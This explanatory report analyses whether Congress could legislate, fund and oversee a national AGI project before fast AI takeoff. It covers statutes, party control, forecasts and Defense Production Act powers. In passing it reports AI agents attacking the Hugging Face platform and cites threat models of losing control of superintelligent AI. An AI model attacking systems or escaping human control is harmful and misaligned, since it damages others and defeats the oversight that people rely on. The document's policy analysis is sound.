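# Could Congress Create a National AGI Project in Time? Statutes, Funding, Oversight and Speed

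## What a national AGI project is and how Congress would create one

A national AGI project is a proposed federal program that would bring the development of the most advanced AI in the United States under unified direction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Today, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often called frontier labs, train the most capable American models. They compete with one another and own or rent the compute (chips and data centers) their models run on. A national project would replace some or all of that competition with a program answering to the president. Congress would have to provide much of what the project needs, including new legal powers, money and an oversight body.

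*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one of the fuller descriptions of a national AGI project. In its "US National Project", the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher think such a project would provide a central place to impose safeguards and would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They nonetheless oppose it, rating its risks of war, authoritarian lock-in and loss of control of the AI as high, and would prefer an international halt. The most practical item for a legislator is their open question of how a centralized project would bring in the other developers. It could pay them, take their computers or take over the companies, and each option would require different action from Congress.

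### Contracts, pooled compute or nationalization

Under a contract programme, the government pays companies to do the work and attaches conditions, such as security clearances for staff, guarded data centers, or a federal say over when a model goes on sale. The companies keep their shareholders and can decline to take part. Congress has to provide money and contracting authority but few powers to compel companies. The weakness of this approach is that a lab can stay out if it earns more from commercial customers or its leaders distrust the administration. The government then becomes a large customer of some labs while others carry on without it.

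A forced pooling of compute would leave the companies privately owned but require them to hand over some or all of their chips and data centers to the program. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that whoever controls the largest clusters largely decides who can compete. The law would need to include compulsory powers, set how much each owner must give up, and provide a way to pay them, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Hospitals, banks and other cloud customers uninvolved in AGI could also lose capacity, so someone would have to decide which contracts take priority.

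Under nationalization, the most far-reaching option, the government acquires ownership or full control of the labs, including their code and model weights (the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned). The public pays whether the government buys the companies or seizes them and compensates the owners. Researchers could still resign after the takeover.

Advocates of a national AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but the comparison does not make clear which form of project they mean. The Army directed the Manhattan Project and the government owned its main plants, but companies such as DuPont built and ran those plants under contract.

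### The 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program"

The idea formally reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. Its recommendations are not binding. The commission sent its annual report to the leaders of both chambers on 19 November 2024, according to the opening letter in USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). In the first of more than thirty recommendations in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the commission asked Congress to "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

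The commission also made two specific requests. One was for Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear authority, with funding, to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. An agency can normally commit only money that Congress has already provided, often for a single year. Multiyear authority lets it promise purchases further ahead, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a data center for one customer.

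The other request was for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which rests mainly on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppliers must fill DX orders first, then orders with the lower "DO" rating, then ordinary commercial orders. The rating would therefore put the programme first in line for new chips, but it would not give the programme chips that companies have already installed. The priority could also extend to electrical equipment, depending on which items the secretary listed.

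Both requests fit the contract form. The recommendation would not merge the labs, pool their existing compute or transfer ownership. The result might not be a national project in the strict sense, because an administration could spread the contracts over several labs and leave them competing.

Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that the commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific funding plan. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued for the proposal by citing China's rapid advances and warning of a shift in global power. On this account, the words "Manhattan Project" conveyed urgency and scale more than government ownership, and a different comparison would have been clearer.

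USCC's definition of AGI would also be hard to use in a statute because it contains two different tests. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second test is much harder to pass. If a programme's powers or funding began or ended when AGI arrived, lawyers would need to know which test applied. The recommendation leaves open which agency would lead, how much it could spend and who would oversee it.

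Congress has passed no law creating the programme in the two years since, although members have introduced bills on other parts of AI policy. The commission did not publicly repeat the request in its next report. USCC's *Recommendations* lists ten key recommendations for 2025, including a single agency for export controls and sanctions, tighter rules on advanced chips, and a national goal for quantum computing by 2030, but none openly proposes an AGI project. One of the ten, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex and could include the proposal.

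### How a bill becomes law

To create the project by statute, a member of the House or Senate would first introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee responsible for its subject. An AGI bill covers several subjects, so the committees on armed services, energy, commerce, science and intelligence could all claim part of it, and each claim can add time. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, and most bills never get one. If a chair wants the bill to advance, the committee hears witnesses, amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber.

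A united majority party can then pass the bill through the House in days, because the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate and passage requires only a simple majority.

The Senate is slower because of the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by refusing to end debate. Ending debate, known as cloture, takes 60 of the 100 senators. Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that senators once had to hold the floor and keep talking, but today one can simply object. Even after cloture, opponents can use up to 30 more hours of floor time, once on whether to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed cutting the 30 hours to 12 and letting bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. That change needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want a decision before Daines retires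 in January.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority instead of 60 votes, but strictly limits what else those measures can contain. A majority can also weaken or abolish the filibuster by setting a new precedent, the so-called nuclear option. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December 2026, has not committed to using that option, and Mesa expects no decision until after the 2028 election.

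Both chambers must then pass identical text. If their versions differ, they either appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single version or send amendments back and forth until they agree. This can take months for large bills. The bill then goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

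### Why the money is a separate step

Congress ordinarily creates a programme in one law and funds it in another. An authorizing statute creates the programme or agency, sets its powers and often names a sum that Congress may provide later. An appropriation lets the agency spend money from the Treasury, and the Constitution forbids spending without one. The committees that know the subject write the authorizing statute. Separate appropriations committees in each chamber write the annual spending bills, for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October, and they may give an authorized programme less than the named sum or nothing.

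The commission's call to "establish and fund" a project is therefore two requests, and Congress may have to renew the funding every year. The Constitution allows Congress to do both in a single act, and it sometimes does. But the importance of each step depends on the form of the project. Existing agencies can already sign contracts, so a modest contract programme might need little more than an appropriation to begin. Forced pooling and nationalization depend far more on the authorizing statute, because money alone gives an agency no power over a company that refuses to sell.

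### Who controls Congress and the White House

Republicans hold the presidency, and they control both chambers of Congress until 3 January 2027, when the 120th Congress replaces the 119th. Democrats then take over both chambers, which they won in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

| | Until 3 January 2027 | From 3 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House (435 seats) | 217 Republicans and 1 independent in the majority, 214 Democrats, 3 vacancies | 260 Democrats, 173 Republicans, 2 seats undecided |
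| Senate (100 seats) | 53 Republicans, 47 in the Democratic caucus | 56 in the Democratic caucus, 44 Republicans |
| White House | Donald Trump, Republican | Donald Trump, until January 2029 |

For the current House, House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* lists 218 Republicans and two vacancies. The gallery changes its count only after a member's departure is announced on the House floor, and the table includes one further vacancy. The incoming figures come from Commander (2026), in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, after a recount in Minnesota. Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on 12 December, as Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reports. The Senate count, which includes two independents who sit with the Democrats, is from Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

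No party has won a House majority this large since 1990, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). With 260 seats, Democratic leaders could lose 42 of their members and still have the 218 votes that guarantee passage. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, if no Democrats defected. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need 30 House Republicans (slightly fewer if they win in Louisiana) and 11 Senate Republicans.

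The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might well attract a dozen or more, since few senators sit near the middle. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought coalitions large enough to override a veto were now conceivable, particularly for bills that return authority from the president to Congress. A national AGI project would mostly move authority from Congress to the president. A Democratic Congress would have to give a Republican president control over the country's most powerful technology, and the president would have to accept Congress's conditions. That bargain seems harder to reach than one would expect from the seat counts alone. Casey Burgat, a specialist on Congress at George Washington University, saw little room for bipartisan legislation of any kind at the moment.

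A bill also expires if it has not passed both chambers when a Congress ends. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. AI bills now pending have about four weeks left, including the holidays. A bill introduced in the first days of the new Congress would have until 3 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office.

That is at most two years, counted from the day the new Congress convenes, not from when some event persuades its members to act. In a rapid takeoff, AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. Under some forecasts of such a takeoff, only one to two years would pass between the event that persuades Congress and the point after which a national project could no longer shape the outcome. Could Congress put the law, the money and the oversight in place within that time?

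## How much time takeoff forecasts leave for legislation

Forecasters rarely estimate directly how much time Congress would have between the event that persuades it to act and the point when a national project would come too late. They usually publish a date by which they expect AI to reach some milestone, and sometimes the number of months between one milestone and the next. The date limits how long Congress can wait, while the number of months limits how long it would have if it waited until takeoff was under way. A forecaster can expect AGI as late as 2040 and still think the final stage of development will take six months.

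In most fast-takeoff scenarios, the last milestone is superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Congress would have to pass a bill well before then, because once the president signed it, the project would still need time to hire staff, sign contracts and take charge of labs or data centers.

### What three scenarios expect of Congress

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm focused on AGI, made the best-known prediction of a government project. *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His abstract on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website (2024) predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, as summarized by Stock Alarm, a market-alert service, the leading labs voluntarily merge under federal coordination, their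 researchers need security clearances, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. Congress would therefore be voting on this spending in roughly the year that AGI arrived.

Aschenbrenner also expected some secrets to leak before the project existed. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. A project that started in 2027 would be too late to prevent those leaks, though it could still protect later discoveries.

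Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have so far held up better than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions in May 2026 and found most of the technical ones correct, supported by evidence or on track. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated the trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. If the technology keeps to Aschenbrenner's schedule and political action continues to lag, Congress will have less time than he assumed.

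*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives Congress almost no role. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced the scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In the milestone table, which Manuel includes in a copy of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. This AI can do the best human coder's work on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher, which can do the same for all cognitive tasks in AI research, follows in August. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the superhuman coder.

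The forecasters estimated that humans alone would need about 3.5 years (42 months) to close one of those gaps, from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. They assumed that AI would make this research 5 times faster at the start and 25 times faster at the end. The work would take 8.4 months at the starting speed and 1.7 months at the final speed. If the speed rises exponentially between the two, it takes about four months, compared with five in the scenario.

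Kokotajlo and colleagues treated these dates as uncertain. In 2027 their fictional AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, but their median dates for the superhuman coder were between 2028 and 2030.

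In the story, the executive branch learns early and moves cautiously. In February 2027, a staffer gives the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers, who include tech industry leaders, argue against nationalization, and he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defense contract. China steals the model anyway, and the White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By August, officials have a contingency plan to pool compute without a new statute. They would use the Defense Production Act to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

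Congress passes nothing in these months that changes the course of events. A footnote explains why it could not stop OpenBrain: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." Early in 2027, only about 200 employees and 50 government officials have full knowledge of OpenBrain's best model, apart from Chinese spies. The officials come from the White House, the defense and energy departments, and two agencies for AI safety and cybersecurity, and none come from Congress. Members cannot start drafting a law in response to something they have not heard about. OpenBrain announces AGI to the public only in July, four months after building the superhuman coder, so Congress would have five months left.

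The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is slower and more hopeful. It sets out "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China open their AI research to each other and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, Congress passes an "AI Transparency Act of 2027" in the opening chapters, but it changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the two countries reach their deal in 2029.

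Without that deal, superintelligence would have come in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. That leaves about three years after the transparency act, the longest of the three timetables, but the last stage would be fast. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes a passage in which only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence if nobody intervenes. Preparations would also have to start before the deal, since *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger and *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, estimates that developing the monitoring technology would take one to two years.

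Plan A is weak evidence about what Congress can do, because the scenario assumes political will that a real president would have to build. A formal treaty, for example, needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting. The scenario also doesn't include a national AGI project. Its 2028 candidates choose among five plans, from a light-touch race to a global moratorium, and none is a federal takeover of the labs. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was a serious omission, because public anger at AI companies could make a takeover the easiest promise for a candidate to explain.

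### How the fast forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project published three updates in 2026 that moved its forecast dates earlier. The first two focused on the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives each forecaster's median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The last column covers the middle 80% of the August forecast.

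| | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | August range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The April change came mainly from tests by METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled human. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that they had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months. After new test results, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6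 had impressed him.

By August the team preferred another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it in a simple calculation of when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, so AI was adding 1 to the normal speed of 1. He thought the added part doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added part would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His full forecast was six months earlier.

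The inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The August medians also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

Even so, the speed of the revisions matters for a legislature. Kokotajlo's median was nearly four years away at the start of 2026 and only 15 months away in August. A committee that had planned around the first figure would have lost about two and a half years of expected time in under eight months. Forecasts can also move later, as the team's did between the publication of *AI 2027* and the start of 2026.

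Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the third update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human research team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

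Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4 percent.

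The team then projected the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. The team's full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, but that date moved later when the team added an assumption about the speedup in May.

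METR's estimate is a weak basis for this forecast. It concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. At the bottom of that range, the same conversion gives a speedup from AI of only about 1.2-fold. The team published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, although it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

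### Slower forecasts

Other researchers expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. If full automation arrives in 2040, six full two-year Congresses and three presidential elections will take place between January 2027 and January 2039. Congress would have time to hold hearings, fund a small program and, if it failed, write a better law.

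Progress may be slower because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Experiments take chips, electricity and time, so even a company with a million automated researchers has to wait for results. The fast forecasts already allow for some of this delay. In *AI 2027*, superhuman coders equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times faster, speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold. Better algorithms account for about half of all progress, and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress doubles. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to reflect that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better methods. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

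The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the bottleneck slows research, and small changes to the assumptions can add months to the timeline. If AI sped up research by only half as much as *AI 2027* assumes at each stage, the four months between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher would become eight. Nobody has yet observed a company whose AI does all the research, so evidence from today's partly automated labs cannot fully settle the disagreement.

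Both fast and slow forecasters allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Lifland, who expects fast progress, thought in August that there was a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. Erdil, who expects slower progress, gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which would be during the next Congress or just before it. That chance may not justify nationalizing an industry, but it is a good reason to have a bill drafted.

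### When the clock starts

Congress could act on a forecast alone. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress argues that automated AI research is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively before anyone has fully achieved it. Acting this early would leave the most time, but members would be voting on a prediction that respectable experts dispute and that may soon be out of date. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, he and his colleagues were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

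Congress can act more easily after a visible incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Kokotajlo reminded the senators that there had been about a thousand agents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December, nearly five months after the attack. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and one was still a discussion draft. An incident can therefore prompt a law other than one merging the labs. A hacking attack more readily suggests testing and licensing, and the incident that would make senators want a merger may come too late or never.

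The latest of the three starting points is the automation of research itself. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group's tabletop exercise, a role-play of AGI development, begins in April 2027 of its scenario, just after a company builds a superhuman coder. The group thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone has built an automated research engineer, but will consider extreme moves afterwards. If that is right, Congress will get the strongest evidence only after most of its time to legislate has passed.

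Suppose that a lab automates its research in June 2028 and that by December 2028 a new national project could no longer affect the outcome. These dates are only an illustration, later than the AI Futures Project now expects and much earlier than Erdil's median. With the same forecast, Congress could have 24, 12 or 6 months:

| What persuades Congress | When | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast itself | December 2026 | 24 months |
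| A serious AI incident | December 2027 | 12 months |
| A lab's announcement that AI now does its research | June 2028 | 6 months |

Secrecy would reduce the last figure. If the lab waited four months before telling anyone, as OpenBrain does, Congress would have two months, with a presidential election in the middle.

The November update leaves less time than this example. In *AI 2027*, four months pass between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. If the researcher arrives in 2027 and the same gap follows, superintelligence comes between about May 2027 and April 2028. If the update persuaded Congress today, Congress would have 5 to 16 months, including the time needed to set up the project. It could get the full two years only if the technology arrived later than these forecasters expect, or if companies or governments deliberately slowed it.

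## What the president can do without a new law

If Congress has only months to act, a president may prefer to start with powers that earlier Congresses granted. In *AI 2027*, officials prepare to take data centers from trailing companies under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the main law for directing private industry in the name of national defense. No court has ruled on such a plan, but lawyers have had a real dispute to analyze since February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Whether a use of the Act is legal depends on exactly what the government demands.

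### What remains of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It originally had seven parts, or titles, and let the president requisition property, fix wages and prices, and force settlements in some labor disputes. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, including the one that contained the requisition power (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). That power would have been the most useful for taking over a lab.

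Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I covers priority orders and allocation, Title III covers financing, and Title VII contains other provisions, including one on voluntary agreements between companies. The president can use them only for national defense, but Congress has gradually widened that term to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. A project to build AGI before China does would probably qualify.

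### Title I: priority orders and allocation

The priority power behind the DX rating also lets the president require a company to accept a government order. For a frontier lab, priority would mean running the government's requests to a model before everyone else's, but the government would get the same product as other customers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers this power well established, including for software. His article, Rozenshtein (2026), *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, is the most detailed analysis of how Title I applies to a lab.

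The president can go further and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense, under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper. It could also order cloud companies to set aside data centers for an AGI project's training runs. The companies would still own the buildings and chips, and they would get the capacity back when the order ended.

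Allocation is the best existing legal basis for pooling compute, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. To control the general civilian supply of a material such as chips, the president would also have to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market.

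Title I of the Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts, so the president could order a lab to perform a service but could not order its researchers to stay and do the work.

### Title III: paying for production

Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to pay companies to expand production, though a lab could turn the money down. The government can also install equipment in private industrial facilities, so it might put its own chips in a lab's data center.

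The sums available under Title III of the Defense Production Act are small for an AGI project. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies need an act of Congress once they exceed $50 million for a given industrial shortfall. The president can waive such conditions in an emergency, as Trump did for medical supplies in March 2020. But a waiver doesn't provide any money, and the fund behind Title III can carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money each year.

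Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in one pandemic law. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, more than half of it for critical chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. Even the full request would be a small fraction of the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend on chips and power.

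The administration has interpreted Title III's purposes broadly. In April 2026, Trump determined that natural gas transmission and storage were essential to national defense. By October, some Defense Production Act money was going to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). If a gas pipeline qualifies, a data center or the power plant beside it probably does too.

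### Title VII: voluntary agreements

Rival companies that coordinate research or divide resources among themselves risk breaking antitrust law. Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government arrange voluntary agreements between them and protects them from antitrust liability for what they do under those agreements. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to use such agreements to speed up weapons deliveries.

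Under a similar agreement, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might share safety findings, pool chips or even train a model together. This would come close to the voluntary merger in Aschenbrenner's scenario. But a lab that expects to win the race has little reason to join, and Title VII gives the president no power to force it to.

Title VII also helps with staffing and information. The president can employ people of "outstanding experience and ability" and keep a reserve of industry executives who volunteer for government service, and a project could recruit its first managers from both groups. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the title's information-gathering power to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argued that parts of the order exceeded the Act, and Trump later rescinded the order.

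### An Act that expires on 11 December

The Act is in force today, 5 December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress last extended it for a long period in 2018. It lapsed from October to November 2025, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, and every renewal since has been short.

| Renewal | When it became law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defense law for fiscal 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
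| Funding law, after the lapse | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defense law for fiscal 2026 | 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The latest renewal went smoothly because it was part of a bill that kept the government open. The Senate passed that bill 90–6 on 8 August and the House passed it 370–48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The renewal clause replaces one date with another, and Congress could do the same again next week.

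A longer renewal has been harder to pass. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031, but the bill still had no Senate companion in August. Congress has until 3 January to pass it, alone or inside another bill. The bill would also limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Since a president can declare a national emergency himself, that limit might not stop him from using the Act for AGI.

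If the Act lapses, the president will lose the authority for priority orders, allocation and Title III financing, but the section on voluntary agreements will remain in force because Congress made it permanent. The Act lapsed for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, and Congress backdated the renewal. Backdating might validate orders that companies had already obeyed, but a lab could still refuse new orders before the renewal.

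### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In January 2026, Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon had originally accepted. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree or risk losing its contract. Officials also threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the DPA, according to Courthouse News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

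Rozenshtein asks whether the government would be demanding a product Anthropic already sells or a new one. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Pentagon could argue that the same Claude without the contract's restrictions is an existing product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, though the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

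Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers from unclear wording, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. Anthropic could also argue that retraining would force it to express values it rejects, which would violate the First Amendment.

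A national project would require more than either of these. A lab might have to hand over its model weights, stop selling to the public and work under the same management as its rivals. By Rozenshtein's reasoning, each step away from priority access to an existing product weakens the government's case. Litigation could also start quickly. He expects a lab to comply under protest, because disobeying carries criminal penalties, and to ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

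The administration never tested any of this. Lawfare, a legal site, reported that by Friday it had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen the supply chain designation. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). The government thus pushed away a lab it would want in a national project.

The threat also drew opposition from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Months earlier, Warren had sponsored the Act's renewal with the Republican Tim Scott. She was then the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles the Act, and could become its chair in January. If a president used the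 Act to merge the labs, Congress might not renew it.

### The Genesis Mission and the June 2026 actions

The Genesis Mission is the closest the administration has come to starting a national AI project on its own authority. The White House announced it in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. The Energy Department leads the effort, and the government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

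A president can therefore create a large program without a new statute by redirecting money that Congress has already provided. But the mission went eight months without a dollar figure, and agencies have to take the $5 billion from existing budgets while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The mission pays for research awards, datasets and facilities that help scientists use AI, but it does not bring the frontier labs under federal direction.

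Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

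This is the best evidence that a president can act against a frontier lab within weeks, but it is weaker evidence that he can run one. Withdrawing a model keeps customers from using it but doesn't give the government the weights or control of the research. The withdrawal also lasted only 19 days, while a national project meant to be the only developer would need to stop rivals from training new models, perhaps for years.

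### The steel seizure case

The main precedent on how far a president can go without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep an impending strike from shutting them down. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to act had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

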